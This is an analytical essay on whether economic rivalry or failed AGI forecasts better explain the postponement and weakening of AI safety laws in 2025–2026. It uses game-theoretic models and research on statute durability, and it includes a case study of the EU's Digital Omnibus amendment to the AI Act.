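# Economic Competition and the Durability of AI Safety Laws, 2025–2026

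## AI safety laws, the ways they are weakened, and two explanations

An AI safety law is a binding rule meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, ranging from discrimination in hiring to a catastrophe caused by the most capable models. The European Union passed the first comprehensive one, the AI Act, in 2024. Colorado, Texas, California and other American states have passed narrower laws. In 2025 and 2026, governments postponed, trimmed or tried to override several of these laws, in some cases before the main duties took effect. They usually cited competition, arguing that strict rules would drive away investment or give the technological lead to a rival such as China.

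Another worry is that some AI safety laws may lose support if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, takes longer to arrive than predicted. Some supporters have argued for the laws on the grounds that AGI is only a few years away. Which of these worries is the greater threat to a law's durability, meaning how far it keeps its content, start dates and enforcement over time?

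### High-risk rules and frontier-model rules

High-risk rules govern AI used in sensitive settings such as employment, credit and policing, or in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes one such rule, which requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants' CVs, to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

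Frontier-model rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how those models are later used. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a framework for managing them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue and 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

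The two kinds of rule have different weaknesses. A ban on biased hiring software addresses a harm that people can suffer today, and supporting it doesn't require a view about AGI, but it applies to many ordinary businesses, which can all object to the cost of complying. SB 53 applies to only a handful of very rich companies, but the argument for it depends much more on what models may soon be able to do.

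### The EU AI Act in its 2024 form

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level covers practices the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The 2024 text had eight such bans, and the Omnibus added a ninth. High-risk systems, the next level, are legal but subject to heavy duties. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws can also count as high-risk, as in robot-assisted surgery.

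The next tier down carries transparency duties. It covers chatbots, which users might mistake for people, and systems that generate images, sound or text, whose output must be clearly marked as artificially generated, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Everything else counts as minimal risk.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The Council and the Parliament, the EU's two legislative bodies, added it during negotiations on the Commission's 2021 proposal (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*). Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 53* (European Commission) exempts open-source models from the documentation requirements unless they pose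 "systemic risk". Providers of models that do pose it must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These extra duties are the EU's frontier-model rules. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

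The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts were to start applying at different times. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the original schedule, as does the text of the law, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*.

| Original start date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to ensure staff understand AI ("AI literacy") |
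| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

Some duties took effect before regulators could penalize violations. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began, and models already on the market had until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

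### How US federal law displaces state law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the dispute there is largely over whether the federal government can override state AI laws. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, divides it into two types. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation states that it overrides state law. In implied preemption, a court infers that it does, because federal rules already fill the whole field, because nobody could obey both sets of rules, or because the state law obstructs a federal goal. In both cases, courts look to the purpose of Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch.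 It has no preemptive force of its own, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorised. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, therefore works indirectly, by telling officials to sue states and to look for conditions they can attach to federal money. Companies must keep obeying a state's AI law unless a court strikes it down.

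Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place, while ceiling preemption stops states from going beyond the federal standard (Duke University, 2022). A federal floor would raise protection in states that have no AI law, and it would not weaken California's rules if they were stricter.

### Five forms of rollback

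Rollback is any legal change that weakens a rule or keeps it from applying. It takes five forms, though not every attempt succeeds.

- Repeal: in May 2026 Colorado dropped its 2024 AI Act for a replacement built on notices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported.
- Delay: the Omnibus moved the start of the EU's high-risk rules to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for products.
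- Narrowing: companies in the EU once had to ensure their staff's AI literacy, and now need only take measures to support it.
- Override by a higher government: in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year block on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1.
- Suspended enforcement: Executive Order 14365 asks federal agencies whether they can make grants depend on states not enforcing their AI laws, which would leave those laws on the books but idle.

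Delaying a law is different from weakening it. If the EU's new dates hold, the duty to check hiring software for bias will take effect sixteen months late but otherwise unchanged, whereas the AI literacy duty is permanently weaker. Counting both as "rollback" would overstate how much protection has been lost.

A postponement can also reduce what the rules cover, because it gives companies more time to release products that may stay exempt. Under the Act's grace period, if a company lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union confirmed this reading in the Omnibus. A postponement also gives opponents another chance to ask for a repeal.

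### The rivalry explanation

The rivalry explanation holds that governments weaken AI laws mainly because they fear losing investment, firms or technological leadership to others. Part of this is regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep business that could go elsewhere. A government that regulates alone loses business to others, or believes it does. The other part is strategic. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, a country wins by reaching the most advanced capabilities before an adversary does and then locking in its lead, so gaining a month matters more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove.

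Abiri collects examples of the rhetoric. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, the AI company OpenAI wrote to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri thinks the reasoning behind the Regulation Sacrifice is mistaken, because leads in AI disappear within months and clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. But the rivalry explanation only requires that governments believe the reasoning, even if it is wrong. This is a large part of the explanation's strength, because a study showing that safety rules cost little will not save a law if ministers are still afraid of falling behind. Each rollback also adds to the pressure by giving other governments a reason to weaken their own laws. The pressure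 is unlikely to end, since there will nearly always be some rival to point to.

### The forecast explanation

According to the forecast explanation, governments weaken AI laws mainly when predictions of imminent AGI, which supporters used to justify those laws, appear false. A law against a future catastrophe imposes costs now, and if it works, the catastrophe doesn't happen, so voters and legislators cannot easily judge whether the danger was real. They can, however, check whether AGI arrived when forecast. If it didn't, opponents have a simple argument against the law, and the experts and officials who repeated the forecast have less credibility to answer it. Governments may then also weaken rules that are useful on any timeline, such as incident reporting, if the prediction helped to pass them.

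This can happen even if AGI is near. People only need to think the warning failed, and they may well disagree about whether it did because definitions of AGI vary.

The more the case for a law relies on AGI, the more vulnerable the law is if AGI does not arrive by the predicted date. Abiri, for example, defends regulation by citing cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and uncontrollable AGI only in the long term. A missed AGI date would weaken the last of these arguments but leave the others largely unaffected.

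### What each explanation predicts

| | Rivalry explanation | Forecast explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws hit | Rules that seem costly to business or that bind firms in an international race, whether high-risk or frontier-model | Frontier-model rules, especially those defended by appeal to imminent AGI; hiring and credit rules mostly spared |
| Timing | When a rival loosens its rules or catches up, or as an expensive start date approaches | After a well-known date passes, or after prominent forecasters push their dates back |
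| Stated reasons | Compliance burden, investment, competitiveness, the lead over China | Exaggerated warnings, a danger that never appeared |

If a government cuts its hiring rules while AGI forecasts are still credible, and cites competitiveness, that fits the rivalry explanation and is hard to reconcile with the forecast explanation. Stated reasons are the least trustworthy of the three kinds of evidence, because officials can pick whichever reason sounds best.

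The two explanations also overlap. If whoever builds AGI first would gain a lasting lead, a forecast that AGI is near is an argument for cutting rules. Longer timelines could therefore weaken the case for frontier-model rules while making the race that threatens those rules somewhat less urgent.

### Other possible causes

Some rollback may have little to do with either explanation. The AI Act leaves much technical detail to harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested these standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. Marcelin and Killmayer noted that by June 2025 journalists were reporting that the work would run into 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Union later said it moved the dates because the standards were late and national authorities had been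 set up late. A government that feared no rival might have done the same. Late standards can explain a delay to the rules that depend on them, but they are a poor explanation for a softer literacy duty.

Another explanation is the private interest of firms, which would often like lighter rules even without foreign competitors. The Center for American Progress (2025), an advocacy group, describes federal preemption as a top priority for the AI industry and says that the largest firms want a more permissive legal environment. This is an opponent's account of the industry's motives and needs checking against other evidence. Abiri likewise argues that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that prefer freedom to accountability. If that is right, foreign competition is the stated reason for lighter rules but profit is the motive, and official statements will look much the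 same as they would if the fear of competition were sincere.

Party ideology could also explain why AI safety laws are weakened. According to Ropes & Gray, Executive Order 14365 alleges that state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" force ideological bias into AI models, and it singles out Colorado's law. That objection doesn't depend on concerns about China or AGI. If ideology were the main cause, cuts would mostly affect anti-discrimination rules and would follow changes of party in power. Party ideology alone does not easily explain the 99 to 1 vote against the ten-year block.

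### What had happened by December 2026

Most of the AGI forecasts that name a year in the late 2020s have not yet come due, so the effect of failed forecasts is still largely out of view. Governments' responses to rivalry are already visible in speeches, postponed start dates and proposed federal bills. A count of rollbacks so far would therefore favour the rivalry explanation even if missed AGI dates turned out to be the larger danger over the following decade. The EU's postponement makes this problem worse, because its high-risk rules are now due to start in December 2027 and August 2028, in the same few years when many of those forecasts will be tested.

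## What theory predicts about rivalry, forecasts and lasting laws

The record is too short to settle the question, but theory can narrow it by showing when rivalry or a failed forecast should lead a government to weaken its law.

### A game between two governments

In a simple model, two governments each have an AI safety law and must decide whether to keep it or loosen it. Keeping the law costs a government c, mostly through compliance work and slower product launches. If only one government keeps its law, it loses business worth m to the other. Each government that loosens its law causes harm h to both countries, because a cyberattack or an engineered virus can cross borders. The table gives one government's payoffs, with c = 1 and h = 3.

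| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff | If m = 3 | If m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | −c | −1 | −1 |
| Loosen | Keep | m − h | 0 | −2.5 |
| Keep | Loosen | −c − m − h | −7 | −4.5 |
| Loosen | Loosen | −2h | −6 | −6 |

If the rival keeps its law, loosening is better when m − h > −c, or equivalently when c + m > h. If the rival loosens, loosening is better when −2h > −c − m − h, which simplifies to the same condition. A government therefore doesn't have to guess what its rival will do.

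With m = 3, c + m is 4, which exceeds 3, so both governments loosen their laws and end up with −6 each. If both had kept their laws, they would have had −1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With m = 0.5, c + m is 1.5, so each government does better keeping its law, whatever its rival does.

The business that a government wins by loosening its law is a transfer from the other country, so the two together are no richer. A government that looks only at its own payoff also ignores the harm it causes abroad, which can lead it to loosen the law even if no business moves. With m = 0, c = 4 and h = 3, a government saves 4 by loosening and suffers 3 in harm, while its neighbour suffers another 3. With hiring or credit rules, most of the harm stays at home. The condition for loosening is still c + m > h, but a rival's lax law does much less damage to the other country.

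In this game, when c + m exceeds h, loosening is the better reply whether the rival is strict or lax. A common argument for keeping AI laws is that China regulates AI too. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that its regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. This evidence rebuts the claim that Chinese companies race without constraint, but in that case it won't keep a Western law in place unless it also reduces how much business or power ministers think they could lose.

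Ministers act on their own estimates of these quantities. Abiri suggests that "zero-sum bias", the tendency to see interactions as more competitive than they are, helps explain why policymakers who sincerely want security accept the case for deregulation. In the game, a minister with this bias overestimates m.

A shared law removes m between the governments it covers. The AI Act does this for the EU's member states, and a federal floor would partly do it for American states. Neither reduces competition with China.

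Repetition helps too. Suppose the governments with m = 3 face the same choice every year, and each keeps its law only as long as the other does. A government that loosens its law gets 0 this year and −6 in every later year, while one that keeps it gets −1 every year. Keeping the law is better if the government values next year's payoff at more than a sixth of this year's. That condition is easy to meet, but each government must also be able to see when the other has loosened its law, and must expect the game to continue.

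### Where the AGI date enters

The date of AGI is not in the table. In a single round, it matters only if it changes m or h. A nearer date may raise m because a strict government may fear losing military power as well as business. It may also raise h because the harm from an unsafe model looks larger.

Suppose c is 1, and a belief in imminent AGI raises m from 3 to 4 and h from 3 to 6. Then c + m is 5, which is less than h, so the law survives. If the forecast later fails and both m and h return to 3, c + m exceeds h and the government loosens the law. This case fits the forecast explanation. Suppose instead that the belief raises m from 0.5 to 5 and h only from 3 to 4. Then c + m is 6, which exceeds h, so the belief itself causes the government to loosen the law. If the forecast then failed, keeping the law would again be the better choice.

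So the forecast explanation holds only if belief in imminent AGI increased the feared harm more than it increased the feared loss of business and power. This is plausible but far from certain for frontier-model rules, and hard to believe for hiring rules, where the feared harm doesn't depend on AGI.

A forecast that the race will end soon can also weaken cooperation, which in a repeated game depends on the threat of later retaliation. A government that expects a permanent winner within two years has little reason to fear retaliation after that. Longer timelines would restore that fear and make cooperation easier.

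### How a race reduces caution

The two-government game treats safety as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as a matter of degree. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

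In the model, success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model has no separate term for the size of the prize. The value of winning is the gap between a team's payoff if it succeeds and its payoff if a rival does. That gap is e, so a larger prize that the winner won't share amounts to a larger e.

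Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff is then roughly s − Δ. If it doesn't overtake, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

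When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Reducing the lead to 0.1 raises that chance to 90 percent, while halving the enmity and keeping the lead at 0.4 lowers it to 20 percent. Close competition and high stakes both reduce caution, and their effects compound.

More competitors also raise the risk of disaster in most versions of the model. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, their risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anyone's capability,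 because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public leaderboards have since given competitors a much clearer view of the race.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include a law in their model, but one can easily be added. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, so it would choose a safety level of 0.1. If the leader's government requires 0.6, the runner-up wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 90 percent to about 50 percent, but the leader's expected payoff drops from 0.1 to zero. A government that shares its developer's view of the race would repeal the law, even though the law makes everyone safer.

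The percentages illustrate the logic and are not estimates. The model also assumes that reducing safety always increases speed, which is one of the points in dispute.

### When strict rules spread

Abiri cites a warning by Tallberg and colleagues that "states with less regulation might gain a competitive edge", which could set off a race to the bottom. Such a race can happen only if companies can escape a rule by moving and the rule costs them enough to make moving worthwhile.

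In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern and called it the "California effect". California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States. Carmakers met them to keep the state's buyers, and other states and the federal government later tightened their own limits. The effect requires a large, rich market that bars products that don't comply. It also helps if companies that have already paid to comply want their competitors to face the same rule.

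Under the "Brussels effect", a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012, companies apply EU standards worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. This can happen even if no other government copies the EU's rules. Bradford lists five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, the political will to set strict rules, a target that cannot move away (such as consumers, unlike capital), and a product that companies cannot cheaply make in both strict and lax versions.

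The AI Act meets some of these conditions. It covers systems sold in the EU wherever the seller is based, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. Companies can threaten to leave the EU market, and Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might do so if the EU's rules proved too strict. Leaving would be expensive for most developers, which keeps m low.

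Frontier-model rules have a better chance of spreading to other countries than high-risk rules because their products are harder to split by market. A developer usually trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so safety tests done to meet EU rules also protect users in Brazil. But a company selling CV-sorting software, a high-risk use, can run bias checks for its European clients and skip them for everyone else. Frontier-model developers can still treat Europe differently by releasing a model late or leaving out a feature there.

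Neither effect has much force in strategic rivalry. A military laboratory, or a Chinese company with mostly Chinese customers, does not need access to the European market. The Brussels effect also depends on the EU's own will to regulate, which fear of falling behind may weaken.

### The case against deregulating to win

According to Abiri, giving up safety rules to win an AI race makes sense only if three assumptions all hold. The first is that a burst of speed creates a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. The second is that the rules slow developers enough to matter (Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, though it assumes high drag). The third is that reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

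Abiri's argument is strongest where he disputes that a lead in AI can last. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though American private investment in AI in 2024 was more than ten times China's. People who expect a lead to last point to the cost of data centres, controls on chip exports and the difficulty of switching platforms. Abiri answers that computing has become cheaper, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new jobs.

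These figures stop in early 2025 and cover only released models, so they miss whatever the leading companies hold back. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the tests had become too easy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, as one would expect if both countries' models were nearing the maximum score. Still, anyone who wants to trade safety for a lasting lead has to explain why this lead would last when earlier ones didn't.

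The evidence on how much regulation slows companies is weaker. Abiri notes that median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. But this compares well-run review with badly run review, while people who want fewer rules are comparing review with no review. Abiri also cites British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision and then raised more money. Such schemes offer firms help and flexibility, so they are little evidence of how much a strict duty would burden companies. Abiri presents a survey of investors as early evidence on AI regulation, but its questions were about digital assets.

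Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, citing the more than $50 billion a year in costs added by the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis. Economists have begun to measure what AI rules cost in practice.

The first two parts of the argument are also in tension. Short leads reduce the value of being first, but they also make any delay more likely to change who is first. If leads last only months, a six-month review like Baidu's can decide who is in front.

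On national security, Abiri argues that tools against AI-driven disinformation and biological weapons, such as labels for synthetic media and screening of dangerous models, depend on regulation. A country that drops these protections exposes itself to the same technology, which its rivals will have within months. Abiri rejects the claim that democracies must reach AGI first so that it carries their values, arguing that a country that builds AGI without safeguards will soon lose control of it because others can steal or copy the model. Abiri also disputes that researchers need the newest models to make them safe, since researchers already have full access to current models and still struggle to fix those models' failures.

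Abiri's reply to the claim that early leaders gain compounding advantages is less convincing. It cites treaties and rules for chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but unlike those technologies, AI might help to invent its successor.

The best reply to Abiri starts from that difference. If AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could be decisive without being durable in any ordinary sense. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. In the safety-race model, there is also a more attractive reason to want a large lead, because only a developer who is far ahead can slow down and be careful without losing the lead.

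This is a good argument for having a lead but a poor one for dropping safety rules to get it. In the model, the lead that permits caution is a lead in capability. A team that gains time by cutting precautions has already given up the safety that the extra time was meant to provide. People who want a safe lead have better options, such as protecting models from theft or controlling chip exports, and they should object to a safety rule only when it causes a long delay and adds little safety.

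Abiri also defends regulation without relying on a forecast, arguing that precautionary rules have "few downsides" if AGI never arrives and many benefits if it does, whether in five years or fifty. But the claim of few downsides relies on the weak evidence about regulatory drag, so anyone who fears a rival can still challenge this defence.

### Which statutes last

In the two-government game, a law disappears as soon as a government would benefit from loosening it. Real legislatures move more slowly. Political scientists' research on which American statutes survive provides a baseline for AI laws, some of which would be amended or repealed even if nobody feared China or believed in AGI.

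The conditions under which a law passes affect how long it lasts. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied when Congress amends significant laws. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, which can protect their preferred policy from later change. In a follow-up project, they found that laws last longer when one party controls the government, when the two chambers hold similar views, and when the law is less divisive and less complex. Divisive and complex laws passed under divided government also reach the courts more often.

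Repeal is rarer than amendment. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched historical newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate which factors led to earlier repeal. Party politics had the largest effects. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had come to power after a long time in the minority.

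These two conditions reinforce each other, according to the pair's shorter account, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (2015). When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity increased the predicted probability of repeal by 208 percent. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Unity on the particular issue also matters. Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, had been the target of more than fifty symbolic votes by 2017. In their book *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Birkhead argue that it survived that year because Republicans disagreed among themselves about it.

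The studies disagree somewhat about compromise. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation covering all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, found that the most durable provisions had gone through long deliberation and several committees. It attributes this to compromise and varied sources of information, which seems to conflict with Maltzman and Shipan's finding about diverse coalitions. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts, since amending a law, repealing it and deleting one provision are separate events. A party that controls the government can also pass a law with votes from both parties. In a 2021 interview with Grossmann, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited evidence from Ragusa and Birkhead's book that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed on one party's votes, even if the total number of votes was the same.

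A law's durability also depends on what happens after it passes. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, followed reforms in areas including taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes the book's six cases as reforms made for the general public without powerful interest groups behind them. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, but it resembles AI safety law more closely than the average statute does. Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. Such reforms create supporters who would lose from a reversal, lead companies to make investments that are hard to undo, and divide the opposition. Patashnik considers it a warning sign when a policy's benefits are spread thinly while its costs fall heavily and soon on a few, which describes frontier-model rules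 almost exactly.

In the interview, Patashnik said laws are most vulnerable in about their first decade. The political scientists Christopher Berry and William Howell found that federal programs become harder to change after roughly ten years, as interest groups and officials build up around them, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. All the AI laws at issue are well under ten years old, and the AI Act is also long and complicated, so an amendment within two years of its entry into force is weak evidence for either explanation. The comparison is loose, however, because the European Union is not Congress.

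Postponing a law lengthens the period in which it is vulnerable to repeal or loosening. Maltzman and Shipan observe that companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect to be rescinded or revised. Once they have invested, keeping the law costs less. In the two-government game with c = 1, m = 2.5 and h = 3, the government loosens the law because c + m is 3.5, which exceeds h. If companies have already spent 0.8 of c and can't recover it, c falls to 0.2 and c + m to 2.7, so the government keeps the law. A delay granted just before companies spend the money leaves the law as easy to abandon as when it passed.

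None of these studies tests whether legislators turn against a law when the prediction behind it fails. The nearest evidence is Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends, when the reason for them is gone. But everyone can see that a war has ended, whereas people who expected AGI by 2027 can move the date to 2030 and keep the same argument for the law.

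## Case study: the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Union amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start. The amendment is called the Digital Omnibus on AI; an omnibus is a single law that changes several others. It postponed the high-risk rules and softened several other rules, but it also added a ban and strengthened the regulator.

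### From proposal to law

The European Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, in a package that would also change EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on one text before 2 August 2026, or the high-risk rules would start on schedule. They separated the AI part from the rest of the package and fast-tracked it to meet that date, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. They were still negotiating the rest when the AI part became law.

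The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026). The two sides had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about Annex I, the list of product-safety laws (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Parliament press release), and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

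Few members of Parliament voted against the amendment, but more than a quarter of those who took part abstained. The legislative process took just over eight months, compared with about three years for the original Act.

### What Parliament and the Council refused

The table compares the 2024 Act with the European Commission's proposed *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) and the final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from the European Parliament and Council of the EU.

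| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Start on 2 August 2026 | Start six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for the products in Annex I | Start on 2 August 2027 | Start twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
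| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| EU register: systems in sensitive areas that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Entry required | No entry | Shorter entry required |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
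| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Similar rules to come under machinery law |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The Commission wanted to end companies' AI literacy duty. It argued that a single rule did not suit every company and that the burden fell hardest on small ones. Parliament and the Council accepted much of this argument but kept a duty on companies. A hospital that uses AI to sort patients must still take steps to teach its staff about the system, but it doesn't have to guarantee that any individual employee reaches a particular level of knowledge.

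The dispute about the register concerned a possible loophole. A company that sells software for a sensitive use, such as hiring, can decide that the software is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The register makes that decision public. The Commission proposed dropping the register entry for these companies. A company would still have had to document its reasoning and show it to regulators on request, but the public would not have known that it had exempted itself. Parliament and the Council kept the entry but removed two items from it.

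They also shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated images, sound, video and text from the proposed six months to four. It covered only systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, and newer ones had to comply from the start.

Smaller companies got most of the relief that the Commission had proposed. The amendment extends several of the 2024 Act's concessions for small and medium-sized companies, including simpler technical documentation, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The Commission also proposed lower maximum fines for small mid-caps, whatever the offence. The final text excludes violations of the Act's bans from this reduction, so a small mid-cap that sells a banned system still faces the full penalty. Simplified quality management, previously available only to the very smallest companies, is now open to small and medium-sized ones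 too. Parliament and the Council withheld it from companies with partner or linked businesses, an exception that the Commission's proposal had left out.

Another change lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. An employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity to tell whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group. The 2024 Act allowed this processing only for suppliers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed allowing it for everyone who builds or uses AI, provided the processing was "necessary". Parliament and the Council agreed to the extension but restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". This provision is hard to classify as a rollback because it gives up some privacy to make discrimination easier to find.

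### A new ban

Negotiators added the ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban covers systems built to produce such material, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly be used to produce it and whose supplier lacks adequate safeguards. A company that uses an otherwise lawful tool for this purpose also breaks the ban. Depictions of adults are covered only if they are realistic and show an identifiable person who has not consented, which excludes cartoons and most artistic nudes.

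The law that extended the deadline for suppliers of hiring software by sixteen months also gave suppliers of image generators about four months to comply with a new ban on nudification. Parliament and the Council were evidently willing to impose new requirements quickly when the harm was already happening and had obvious victims. This is consistent with the rivalry explanation, since few governments would expect to lose much investment by banning nudification apps. But it shows that concern about regulatory burden did not stop every new rule.

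### Wider exemptions for products

Parliament and the Council went further than the Commission on products by narrowing the definition of a "safety component", one of the main routes by which AI in a product becomes high-risk. AI that only helps users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, the high-risk rules would probably not apply to software that reduces a lift's electricity use, but software that controls its brakes would still be covered.

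They also told the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, which duties for high-risk AI systems it can limit because a product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. If the Commission applies that condition strictly, makers of medical devices will avoid duplicate paperwork and patients will be just as well protected. If it interprets "equivalent" loosely, it could use the same power to narrow the Act.

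The Omnibus removes machinery entirely from the AI Act's main system for high-risk products. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the high-risk rules for other products. The maker of an industrial robot will then have similar duties under a different law. If the Commission misses the deadline, neither set of requirements will cover the robot until the new ones apply.

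### How much delay the late standards justified

The EU's stated reason for the new dates was that standards, guidance and national authorities were late. A company can comply without harmonised standards, but it has to guess what regulators will accept. The standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline, and many of the standards and guidelines were still under development when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case.

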